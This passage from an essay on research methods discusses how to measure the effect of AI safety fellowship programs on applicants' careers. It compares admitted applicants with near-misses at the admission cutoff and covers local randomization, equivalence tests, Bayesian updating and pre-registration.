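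A pooled estimate also hides differences between programs. An average effect of 10 points could mean that every program adds 10, or that half add 20 and the rest add nothing. The largest programs would dominate the average unless the researchers weighted the programs differently. Kairos says that SPAR received 6,000 applications in its latest round and expects to accept well over 500 people, many times the size of a LASR Labs cohort. Programs that expect good results may also be more willing to take part, which would make the average overstate the effect of programs across the field.

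Some people will appear more than once, perhaps because one program narrowly rejected them and another admitted them. Counting them as separate people would make the estimate look more precise than it is, so each person needs the same code in every program's records.

### Finding cutoffs that nobody published

Staff at some programs may not remember the cutoff score, or may never have set a formal one, but researchers can often find a cutoff in the admission records. Mountjoy (2025), in *Marginal Returns to Public Universities*, found cutoffs this way using the records of applicants to the 35 public universities in Texas who finished high school between 2004 and 2014.

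Nearly all of these universities publish test scores that guarantee admission, but many of them also admitted students with much lower scores. Mountjoy divided the applications into about 700 groups by university, year, type of test, and whether the applicant was in the top quarter of their high school class. In each group, Mountjoy tried every test score as a possible cutoff and kept the one with the largest jump in admission and enrollment. Many of the cutoffs were round numbers, such as 800 or 900 on the SAT, even though the search did not favor round numbers. This is good evidence that the search found rules that admissions offices had really used.

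About 20% of the cutoffs from the first search failed one of the standard checks for manipulation, perhaps because applicants knew about the cutoffs. Mountjoy excluded those cutoffs from the main analysis, though including them gave similar results.

Mountjoy then set every cutoff to zero and combined the groups. Crossing a cutoff raised the chance of admission by 27 percentage points and the chance of enrolling by 15. Students who enrolled because they crossed a cutoff became 12 points more likely to complete a bachelor's degree and eventually earned 8% more.

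These averages combine two groups of students. About half would otherwise have gone to another four-year college, usually a less selective one, while most of the rest would have started at a two-year college. Mountjoy estimated larger gains for the two-year group. A pooled study of AI safety programs would also combine two groups, since some near-misses would join another fellowship and others would get no training.

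AI safety programs could use the same search, with a separate group for each program, cohort and research track. But a search through 20 possible cutoffs in a cohort of 60 applicants may pick out a jump that happened by chance. Researchers should ask staff what rule they used and check it against the records, as the Start-Up Chile researchers did. They should also choose the cutoff before they see any data on applicants' later careers.

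### Local randomization

Small cohorts might also suit local randomization, which treats applicants in a narrow window around the cutoff as if a lottery had decided who got in. *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Cattaneo, Idrobo and Titiunik, 2023) explains that the method assumes that, inside the window, chance decides who lands on each side of the cutoff and the score itself has no effect on later outcomes.

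The second assumption doesn't follow from the first. Cattaneo and colleagues give the example of an exam with a pass mark of 70. Students with 68 or 69 may be discouraged because they came so close to passing, and this would affect their later work even if the marks were assigned at random. A fellowship that tells applicants their exact scores could create the same problem.

If both assumptions hold, researchers don't need to estimate a slope, so they avoid the three- or fourfold increase in sample size. They can also use an exact test, which is valid for any number of people. Suppose the window contains five admitted applicants, all of whom enter the field, and five rejected applicants, one of whom does. If admission made no difference to anyone, the same six people would have entered the field whichever five were admitted. There are 252 ways to choose five people out of ten, and in 12 of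 them the two groups would differ by at least this much in either direction. The p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if admission had no effect, is therefore 12 ÷ 252, or 4.8%.

The test protects against false positives, but a small study can still miss a real effect. If four of the five admitted applicants had entered the field instead of all five, the gap would have been 60 percentage points and the p-value about 21%.

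Researchers can choose the window by starting with the applicants closest to the cutoff and widening it until the two groups start to differ in traits recorded on the application form. This check is weak while the window is small, because a comparison of ten people will miss most real differences. *The Local Randomization Framework for Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2018) points out that local randomization also works when scores take only a few values. That could help programs that use coarse ratings, such as BlueDot Impact's scale from "strong no" to "strong yes", although people with neighboring ratings may still have quite different prospects.

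### What a non-significant result would mean

Even a pooled study could easily end without a statistically significant result. Suppose 56% of 120 admitted applicants are in the field, compared with 50% of 120 near-misses. The 95% confidence interval for the 6-point gap runs from about −7 to 19 points. That range includes both no effect and an effect large enough to please any funder, so it would be wrong to conclude that fellowships don't work.

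Researchers should therefore report the confidence interval and the minimum detectable effect. The review *Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2021) warns against the common practice of calculating a study's power from its estimated effect, because the result is often unreliable.

An equivalence test can provide evidence that an effect is small. Before seeing the data, researchers choose the smallest effect that would matter, say 5 points. They conclude that the true effect is smaller than that only if the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −5 and 5. Here the interval runs from about −5 to 17, so they can't draw that conclusion. Even if the two groups did equally well, the study would need about 540 people in each group to pass this test.

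A Bayesian analysis combines the data with what people believed beforehand. Suppose a funder expects an effect of about 5 points, with a standard deviation of 10. After seeing the 6-point gap, the funder should expect 5.7 points, with a standard deviation of 5.4. The chance that the program helps rises from 69% to 85%, but the chance that it adds more than 10 points falls from 31% to 21%. If the program costs $50,000 per fellow, the expected cost is nearly $900,000 for each additional person in the field. The funder can act on that estimate even though the result was not statistically significant.

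The answer depends on the starting belief, which may differ between a program and its funder. If the program had expected an effect of 15 points with the same uncertainty, it would now expect 8.6. The data would have reduced their 10-point disagreement to about 3 points, so the study would be useful even though most people would call it inconclusive.

### The few best fellows

The most important objection to studying borderline applicants is that they would rarely include the people who have the most impact, because those people get in easily. Someone who has worked with ML4Good said that its bootcamps are mostly for the best three participants, who often seem to have more impact than the other 12 combined. Kairos also assumes that a few people account for much of the value of its programs.

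Thomas-Walters replied that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to succeed without a fellowship, so the program may make more difference to borderline applicants.

The reply is plausible as a claim about the chance of entering the field, but it doesn't follow that the total benefit is larger at the margin. Suppose one person in a cohort of 60 does half the good, as another reader of the audit suggested might happen. That person does as much good as 59 typical fellows. If the program raises a typical fellow's chance of entering the field by 10 points, raising the top fellow's chance by about 0.2 points does as much good. Raising it from 90% to 95% would account for a third of the program's total benefit. Even if the top fellow was certain to enter the field, the program might get them there sooner, and six months of their work would be worth about 30 years of a typical fellow's.

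The objection is weaker if programs can't recognize future stars. The senior researcher whose ratings the audit cited at first misjudged one of two eventual stars. Some future stars may therefore be near the cutoff or among rejected applicants. But if one fellow in 60 is a star, a study with 400 admitted applicants would include only about seven, too few to measure the program's effect on them. Counting who works in the field would also give a star the same weight as everyone else.

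The objection is therefore another reason to use the study to decide whether to add places to a program, not whether the program should exist. Different cutoffs could extend the evidence somewhat. MATS became much more selective between 2022 and 2025, so many people it rejected in 2025 might easily have got in three years earlier. *Extrapolating Treatment Effects in Multi-Cutoff Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Cattaneo, Keele and colleagues, 2018) develops methods for using several cutoffs to estimate effects on people who are not close to a cutoff.

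If the admission cutoff differed between two years, researchers would compare applicants accepted in the lenient year with applicants who had the same scores but were rejected in the strict year. They would then subtract any difference in outcomes between the two years among applicants who scored below both cutoffs. This requires that scores mean the same thing each year and that the job market changed equally for stronger and weaker applicants. It doesn't measure the program's effect on applicants who scored above both cutoffs.

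Researchers could also start with people who have founded organizations or led important research, and check which programs had admitted or rejected them. If several had succeeded after a rejection, that would support Thomas-Walters's reply, though there would be too few cases for a precise estimate.

### Protecting the study from its authors

Thomas-Walters wants researchers to register an analysis plan. It should list the cohorts and cutoffs, how many near-misses to include, and what counts as AI safety work. Programs should hand over their complete score files before anyone looks up applicants' careers, so that no program can withdraw a disappointing cohort or change a few scores. Everyone should also agree to publish the results, whatever they are.

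Thomas-Walters also wants the person who classifies the jobs not to know which applicants were accepted. This is difficult because LinkedIn profiles often list the fellowship. One researcher could copy out each person's job title, employer and a short description of the work, omitting any mention of the programs, and a second could classify the job. Having two people classify a sample independently would show how much the results depend on personal judgment.

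Researchers also need to search equally hard for accepted and rejected applicants. When Kairos looked for past participants who now work in AI safety, an AI agent did the initial research and staff checked each person it found. The same method would make it easy to look up thousands of rejected applicants. But staff who check only the people an agent finds will catch its false positives and not the people it missed. If narrowly rejected applicants are harder to find online, the program will look more effective than it is.

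Asking past applicants for consent to use their data gives them more control, but rejected applicants may be less likely to reply than accepted ones, which would bring back differential attrition. Thomas-Walters mentions the alternative of documenting a legitimate interest in using the data without consent. This would keep more people in the study, provided that data protection law allows it and applicants can object.

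The study can also limit what each researcher sees. The program could give only names to the researchers who look up careers and only scores to those who analyze the data, with a code linking the two. The study should report results only for large groups, because a report that one of five near-misses from a particular cohort had found a job could identify that person to friends.

Kairos is building a database, Talent Commons, that could eventually make such studies routine. It will hold information about program participants and job applicants, who can see their profiles, add to them or opt out. Kairos was piloting it in 2026 with several organizations in the United States, and hopes it will also help track the impact of programs. Kairos' job advertisement *Contract Software Engineer* lists MATS, Horizon, Constellation, BlueDot Impact and 80,000 Hours as examples of organizations that could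 use the database, and describes importing records from Airtable, controlling who can see them and logging each use.

Talent Commons mainly helps organizations find people to hire, which creates two problems for an evaluator. Rejected applicants who have lost interest in AI safety have little reason to stay in the database, so those who remain may be unusually successful. The database may also help near-misses find jobs, which would shrink the gap between them and the fellows. Programs could reduce the first problem by asking applicants on the application form, before anyone knows the decision, for permission to study their careers, and by keeping that permission separate from the choice to appear in a recruitment database.
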